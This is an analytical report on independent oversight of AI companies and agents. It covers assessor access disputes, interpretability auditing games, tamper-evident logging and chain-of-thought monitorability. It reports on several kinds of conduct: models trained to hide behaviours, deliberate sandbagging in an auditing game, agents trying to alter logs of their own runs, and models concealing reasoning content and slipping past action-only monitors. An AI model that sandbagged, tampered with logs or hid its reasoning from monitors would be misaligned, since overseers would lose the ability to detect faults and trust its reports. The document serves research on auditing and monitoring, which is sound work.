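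Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI had provided less access than it announced in November, and that the November announcement already fell short of Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. So Apollo knew it was accepting a compromise, and the dispute is about whether OpenAI then gave it even less.

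A narrow start can be reasonable. Apollo had suggested in July that a first pilot for developing methods might cover only the training data between two checkpoints. But the pilot at OpenAI is supposed to assess four claims. Examining one part of one model's training could reveal that training rewarded subversion there, but it couldn't rule this out for the rest of the training, and it would provide almost no evidence about internal use. If Meinke's description is right and the scope doesn't change, Apollo could at best find evidence against the first claim and would have to leave the third unassessed.

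Before the dispute became public, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, but also said that they did not meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem right. They also show a weakness of voluntary access, because the company decides what its promise meant after it has received credit for making it. Legal powers of inspection would reduce that freedom, but the autumn agreements aren't based on such powers.

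### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published an assessment it had made without that access, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

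METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and even this modest extra access led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had modest access. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". For an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no redactions. METR changed some details after Anthropic's feedback but none of its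 conclusions.

The verdict is awkward for both sides of the argument about a cap. Under permission ≤ f(access), a review of a single document would justify very few permissions, and Anthropic would have had to restrict models that METR thought were probably low-risk. Under permission ≤ g(evidence), Anthropic could give its agents more freedom because limited capability counts as evidence, but that evidence weakens as models improve.

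A simple bound illustrates how quickly this could happen. Let a be the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, s the chance that it is capable of succeeding, and d the chance that monitors stop it in time. The risk is then at most

a × s × (1 − d)

if each figure is a cautious estimate that takes account of the others. Someone who knows nothing about the model's aims has to set a to 1, and someone who doesn't trust the monitors has to set d to 0. The figures below are invented.

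| Situation | a | s | d | Greatest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, nothing known about its aims or the monitors | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Much more capable model, nothing else known | 1 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| The same model, with monitors that stop 90% of attempts | 1 | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| The same model and monitors, with good evidence that it rarely has such aims | 5% | 20% | 90% | 0.1% |

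In the first row, assessors only have to inspect the model's abilities. Once the model becomes more capable, the company needs evidence about the model's aims and the company's monitors to bring the risk back down to 0.1%. Assessors would look for evidence about aims in the model and its training, but they would have to inspect the company to judge the quality of its monitors. In October, METR doubted the evidence on both, though this mattered less than it would with a stronger model.

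Even the first row depends on tests, and a model that deliberately underperformed on them would make s look too small. So a company might reasonably make any permission based on limited capability temporary, and set a date or a level of ability at which it lapses unless there is better evidence by then.

### Independence, staff and authority

The writer SE Gyges objects that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to oversee AI companies. The autumn agreements address some of these complaints better than others.

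Assessors may not be fully independent, because a company that invites them into its offices can decline to invite them back. An assessor might soften a report for that reason without being asked. The October review is some evidence against this, because METR criticised Anthropic sharply while Anthropic held a veto, and Anthropic let the criticism stand. But one review can't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, devices and a workspace. OpenAI must still approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is sensible because they will see confidential information, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it.

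Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own, which suggests good motives. But an assessor has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it.

Money can partly solve the shortage of staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably hire more people. Six people will still see only a small part of what happens at a company the size of Anthropic, and they have to choose where to look. Apollo answers this kind of complaint by arguing that outsiders don't need to match a developer's knowledge of its own systems. They can specialise in detecting scheming, which isn't central to making a product, and spread the cost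 of that research across several developers. This works only if several developers give them access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The complaint that evaluators lack authority is the hardest to answer. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its published terms don't give it the power to delay a release or withdraw an agent's permissions. Instead, the evaluators mostly offer public disclosure. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research says that being able to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the pilot. Transluce also accepts that embedded assessments can't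 replace other forms of public oversight.

Publicity can work, and Meinke's statement put pressure on OpenAI within weeks, but it depends on customers, investors or politicians caring about the result. An inspection cap would give assessors more leverage, because an agent could not receive certain permissions until the assessors had the access they needed. But a cap based on access alone would allow those permissions whatever the assessors found.

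## Whether looking inside a model finds what testing misses

Giving an assessor more access to a model makes the invoice agent safer only if the assessor finds serious faults that ordinary tests would have missed. Researchers usually study how often this happens through auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault that others have planted in a model. Since December 2025, two such games and one experiment on naturally occurring behaviour have tested the main interpretability tools. The results were mostly disappointing, although developers have had some success with the same tools.

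### How the tools work

The tools either read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, or change them.

A linear probe is the simplest. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, and w and b are values that researchers fit to labelled examples. To build a deception probe, they might tell a model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, then find the w and b that best separate the activations in the two cases. They can then watch the score while the model does other work. Probes take little compute to run, but a probe only detects the differences it was fitted to, and the examples may differ in ways nobody intended.

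A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It learns the features during training, and researchers label them afterwards, often with another model's help, by looking at the text that activates each one. If a feature labelled "urgent request for money" were active whenever the invoice agent accepted a new bank account, an investigator would have a possible explanation to test. But the dictionary can leave out features that matter, and the labels can be wrong.

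A steering vector changes the model's computation. Researchers record activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one from the other to get a direction v. They then add some multiple of it while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

An investigator can ask the same question with and without the added vector and compare the answers.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. An investigator could ask whether the invoice agent's activations contain any sign of suspected fraud. Researchers train an oracle on activations whose contents they already know, so the accuracy of its answers about anything else depends on how well that training carries over.

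Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a text explanation z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

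where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The NLAs in the paper recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations, and their explanations become more informative as training goes on.

However, that formula only requires the explanation to help the second copy rebuild the activation, not to be true. Researchers normally start the training with another model's plausible summaries of text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA started on entirely implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as accurately, but 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Even well-made NLAs invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read their output for recurring themes and check those by other means. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation they explain.

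### Finding planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many of these tools on the same task. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems as complete.

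The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and set-up, or 11,648 times in all.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
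|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and imitation of the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and a forced start to the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three techniques, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best set-ups were all black-box. The investigator can have the model continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format (raw text completion), write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the investigator dictates. None of these techniques helped until a second model generated a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. An ordinary chat service may not allow some of these techniques, so the result supports giving auditors more access than a customer has, but not access to the model's internals.

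White-box tools helped on only some models. Among models with weaker training against confessing, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference when these models had learned from example conversations instead. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

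The black-box methods were also unreliable. Raw text completion with the helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, perhaps because those models had learned from documents and the technique makes them write similar text. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who had tried a tool only on the easy models would have trusted it far too much.

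Looking inside the model sometimes helped. One set of models opposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs on one of these models. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by showing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14. Two of the black-box techniques raised it to 15, so the investigator could have discovered the behavior without internal evidence.

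The success rates also don't show how often auditors would detect faults in ordinary models, because every model in the experiment had something to find and the investigator had that information. It was allowed ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. The experiment did not measure how often the investigator would have flagged a harmless model.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

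A tool can give accurate evidence without improving the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

Investigators may make little use of a tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs where the investigating agent could complete raw text without a helper model, it never did so. When it could dictate the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

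A tool can also waste the investigator's time. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have. The agent noticed differences between the steered and unsteered answers and followed false leads, which is probably why honesty steering did so badly. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

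An investigator may see the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. For the models that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor of the invoice agent might similarly see a feature for urgent requests, ask whether the agent can recognise fraud, get a sensible answer and move on.

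Better investigators might narrow this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the design of the tools to matter less as agents improve. But human experts had much the same trouble a few months earlier.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

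In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes, but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
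| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have done about as well or better. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving each sandbagging model at least 90%, but the direction of the mistakes is clear. One model, Yew, was a padded copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look like a larger model, so the team expected it to do better and its ordinary failures looked deliberate.

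In the first phase, the probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many different tests, compared both with ordinary conversation and with the trusted reference model. No other model scored high so consistently. But the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed.

The team had some reason to distrust the probes. Harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, triggered them. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but a larger and more varied sample later showed that this was a false alarm. On Oak, the final-layer probe failed completely, which the team noticed because the score didn't rise when they told the model to underperform. So the probes were better than the black-box methods in this game, but the team couldn't tell how much better while they were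 playing it.

Training was the most effective method. The team trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a given test. This restored Cedar's full performance and showed that it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on the one task where Oak was underperforming. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have been enough to catch it.

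Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, so the team kept suspecting it, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. A gain therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The size of the gain can also mislead, since Oak's hidden ability was worth only 13 points on that task.

However, an assessor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging. They can train a copy of the model on a correct example and then measure its ability, whether or not the original was underperforming. This would make tests of dangerous capabilities more trustworthy. It would help the invoice company much less, because the company already knows that the agent can pay a supplier correctly and wants to know whether it will do so.

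The result also fits badly with a cap based on the three-level access scale, which ranks full activations above fine-tuning. In this game, the blue team could read activations before it could train the models, and training caught the sandbagging model that the team had been ready to deploy.

One team and five models are too few to establish a general failure rate, and Taylor and colleagues don't estimate one. The red team was also trying to win. In an easier practice game, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. A model that started to sandbag by itself might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the investigation, which the models in this game could not do, and one-example training could then work less well.

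### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In both games, researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the fault. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for surprising responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

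In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The old names had apparently misled the model, although they didn't affect what the program did.

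Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction task. Another AI model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also call an interpretability tool up to five times. The scores below are for Gemma, on 1,294 proposed edits. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the predictor ranked every edit that substantially changed the behaviour above every edit that didn't.

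| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also tried more tool calls and different prompts, and had another AI model search overnight for better settings, but none of this helped.

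The predictors did use the tools, but the tools could mislead them. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Its prediction had been closer to the truth when it saw only the conversation. An invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake by copying an account number from an unrelated field, and an auditor could misread it in the same way.

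In other cases the NLA corrected a wrong guess, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Its output made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

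This is a narrower test than an audit. Anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens, and a complete CHIVE investigation costs only $1 or $2. The tools are most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude steering, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. All three tools read activations, so methods that trace the model's computation through its weights might do better. Even so, it is a bad sign if a tool can't explain cases where people can check its answer.

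### Planted faults and natural ones

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier games with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves something unusual in the activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the programming example, however, the misleading names were already in the prompt, so the predictor learned nothing new from a tool that listed them and still had to work out that they had caused the mistake.

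So results from planted faults may make the tools look better than they are. These results could also make the tools look worse, because the researchers in both games trained their models specifically to resist discovery, and a model with an ordinary fault has had no such training. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Whether looking inside a model finds what testing misses probably depends on the fault. If an attacker poisoned the training data so that the invoice agent would accept one particular bank account, the result might resemble a planted fault, and a tool might show the account in places where it didn't belong. An agent that gave too much weight to polite, urgent emails would be more like the CHIVE cases, because everything a tool could point to would already be in the email. The fault people most want to look inside for is a hidden aim that developed during training, and nobody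 knows which of these cases it would resemble.

The researchers are unlikely to be biased against the tools. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote all three studies and the paper that introduced NLAs. Two of that paper's lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, also worked on the CHIVE experiment, in which NLAs brought no improvement.

### Successes in 2026

Developers have nevertheless learned useful things by looking inside their models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to examine one conversation that mentioned vodka. Its explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This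 led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

The model's use of Russian was visible in its output without an NLA, but the tool helped find the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. Karvonen and colleagues question even that contribution. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. One model ranked the faulty data first in nine out of ten attempts, and the other did so in three. But a developer with five guesses still has to decide which to investigate, and the NLA gave the researchers a reason to look at the training data.

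NLAs also improved results in an auditing game with a harder goal, though most attempts still failed. Researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a single hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Earlier auditors had mostly succeeded by tracing the habits back to the training data, which an outside assessor may not have.

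Interpretability has also become a regular part of Anthropic's pre-release assessments. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* notes that the company's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced such audits in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a more developed procedure, in which an AI investigator with an NLA read transcripts and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written or contained something its behaviour did not show. Another Claude model grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

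Some of these findings would matter a lot to the invoice company. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations apparently represented the user as having approved it. In others, it broke a rule and represented this internally as wrong, but described the action as routine. Both might look like an unauthorised payment in a log. The company might prevent the first by making approvals clearer, but the second would be a reason to take away the agent's bank credentials.

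Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. That may well be right, but the procedure alone could not have established it. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most of them came from an early version of the model. The NLA therefore helped explain suspicious behaviour that other methods had found. It was not used to search for faults in behaviour that looked normal, which an auditor would have to do for an agent with a clean test record.

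Probes have had the clearest practical success. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use them to catch jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The setup is similar to the one Nanda suggested, in which a probe runs before an AI classifier that takes far more compute. Developers can test these probes by collecting thousands of jailbreak attempts and thousands of innocent requests, then counting how many of each set off the probe. They can't test probes for hidden aims in the same way, because nobody has a comparable collection of models in which such aims arose naturally.

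The same bulletin describes a study in which audits before deployment caught models that openly sabotaged work, but people had to read the transcripts. Automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage.

### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose an auditor inspects the model behind the invoice agent and the tool raises no alarm. How reassuring this is depends on how many faults the tool catches. To take some round numbers, assume that 1% of models like this one have a serious fault, and that the tool also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. For 10,000 models, the results would look like this:

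| | Tool that catches 95% of faults | Tool that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models caught | 95 | 50 |
| Faulty models missed | 5 | 50 |
| Sound models with a false alarm | 495 | 495 |
| Sound models with a clean reading | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean reading | About 0.05% | About 0.5% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | About 16% | About 9% |

A clean reading from the better tool cuts the chance of a serious fault to about a twentieth of what it was, while one from the weaker tool only halves it. The auditor may have had the same access in both cases, so a rule that caps permissions by access alone would give both agents the same ceiling, even though the agent checked with the weaker tool is about ten times as likely to have a serious fault.

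In general, let p be the chance of a fault before the inspection, d the share of faults the tool catches, and a its false-alarm rate. The chance of a fault after a clean reading is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The company could also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. If it wanted the chance of a serious fault to be at most 0.1% before letting the agent pay freely, it would need a tool that caught about 91% of faults. More access can help only by raising d or by giving people better grounds for their estimate of d.

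Even with the better tool, about five out of six alarms would be false. A company that permanently withdrew an agent's permissions after every alarm would mostly be restricting sound models, and its auditors might soon stop taking alarms seriously, as the blue team did with its probes. A second check is often worthwhile. If another tool with the same error rates but unrelated errors also raised an alarm, the chance of a real fault would rise from 16% to about 78%.

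Nobody knows d, the share of faults a tool catches, for the most important faults, and this uncertainty can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a fault, and auditors are 90% sure that their tool catches 95% of such faults but think there is a 10% chance that it catches none. After a clean reading, the chance of a fault is about 0.15%, nearly three times what it would be if they were sure of the 95%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the tool doesn't work.

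The experiments so far are far from ruling out that possibility. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones. Even catching both sandbaggers would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the team's methods catch more than 22% of such models. If the 12–15% success rate with NLAs were a detection rate, it would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.9%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the auditor had to identify the exact motive, and noticing that something was wrong would have been much easier.

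Developers already have to make this kind of inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. Part of the argument, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and how it trained the current ones, is roughly that p is low. Another part relies on the results of its alignment assessment, and how much those lower the estimated risk depends on d. METR was in effect questioning d when it said in October that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

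Developers could get better estimates by saving a copy of a model before repairing any naturally occurring fault, mixing these copies with sound models, and asking outside auditors to tell them apart. The early version of Opus 4.6 that switched languages is a good example, since nobody planted the fault and Anthropic knows the cause. The test would measure both missed faults and false alarms. Auditors would have to catch 59 faults out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95%, and even then the collection would contain only faults that somebody had already found.

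## What logs, written reasoning and secure hardware can show

If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice, the company will want to know what else the agent paid, why it approved the payment, and whether the model that was running was the one the auditors had inspected. The company may be able to find out without interpreting any activations. Logs can show what the agent did, its chain of thought may show why, and secure hardware can show which model was running.

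### Complete and tamper-evident logs

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Logs are most useful for monitoring and investigating, and they must be complete for both. An entry for a payment should include the invoice the agent read, the tool it called, the amount and account number it entered, the bank's reply, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The harness should write these entries, because an agent that kept its own log could leave things out.

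Even then, the company can't tell from the log alone that nothing is missing. It can number the entries, so that a deletion leaves a gap, and compare them with a record someone else keeps. If the bank statement shows 201 payments and the log shows 200, either the log is incomplete or someone else has used the agent's credentials.

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. The usual method relies on a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short string that will almost certainly be different if anyone alters the file. Each entry e gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

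hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the account number in entry 50, that entry no longer matches its hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards, so the company should also send the latest hash to its auditor, perhaps once an hour. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without the auditor noticing. However, the method protects whatever the harness wrote, including a false supplier name copied from a forged invoice.

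Agents may try to change the records. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter the logs of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR found no evidence that any of them managed to alter their recorded reasoning.

### Logs that nobody can read

A good log makes an agent auditable, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify its actions. The agent is legible only if people can also understand its decisions. A perfectly auditable agent can still be hardly legible, especially on long tasks.

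Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation of agents doing AI research that generated almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all. The invoice agent's log for one day might fill a few pages, which the clerk could read in a few minutes. If the company later let the agent negotiate contracts and manage other agents, the log would grow much longer and mistakes would become more expensive.

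Reviewers can ask another model to summarise a long log, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that this leaves reviewers so much freedom in their analysis that others may be unable to reproduce the results. Their software has reviewers specify in advance which kinds of behaviour they are looking for. A model then labels the agents' work along a timeline, and reviewers can trace each label back to the original text. In the research evaluation, the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. Reviewers would have struggled to see this from individual entries. The labels only describe what the agents did, so reviewers need other evidence to explain why they did it.

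### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

A chain of thought can show why a model acted if the text reflects the computation that produced the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warned that developers' design choices could make this impossible. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported later that year that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

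Written reasoning has been informative partly because models needed it. A model that can't do every step of a hard problem internally has to write some of them down. If the invoice agent can look up a supplier, compare two account numbers and decide to pay without writing anything, a monitor has no reasoning to read.

Models have recently become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same tests, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them write out any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong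 competition student about 40 minutes. Until then, no model in these tests had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long a task can take a human before Astra's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Before Astra, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

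The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 problem sets. To get a sensible figure, the researchers added 10 imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed Astra would fail all of them. Without that assumption, their best estimate would have been two and a half hours.

They also found that text can help a model even when it gives a reader no useful information. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition maths question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were irrelevant to the problems, but they apparently let the model do more computation. So a long chain of thought may have improved an answer even if its words don't explain that answer.

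### Control over what the reasoning shows

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. In tests where models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

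In March 2026, OpenAI considered it good news that models had poor control over their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased quickly with more post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and with more time to think. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, and training on model-generated data can both increase control. The effect may depend on the kind of training, but the March result is no longer very reassuring.

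Better control doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls this an open question, and the kind of control seems to matter. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about monitoring. A model's ability to begin sentences in a set way predicted whether it would then obscure its reasoning, but its ability to change the case of its letters didn't. A company would therefore learn little from one overall score for control.

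### The link with pretraining

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, connects unwritten reasoning with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

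Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity after pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, as do some changes to its architecture. They call this ability and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale up.

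This may explain why the change seemed so sudden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published perplexity figures show little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved mostly through post-training and written reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model improves on it further. If the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, that model will probably do even more reasoning without writing it down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

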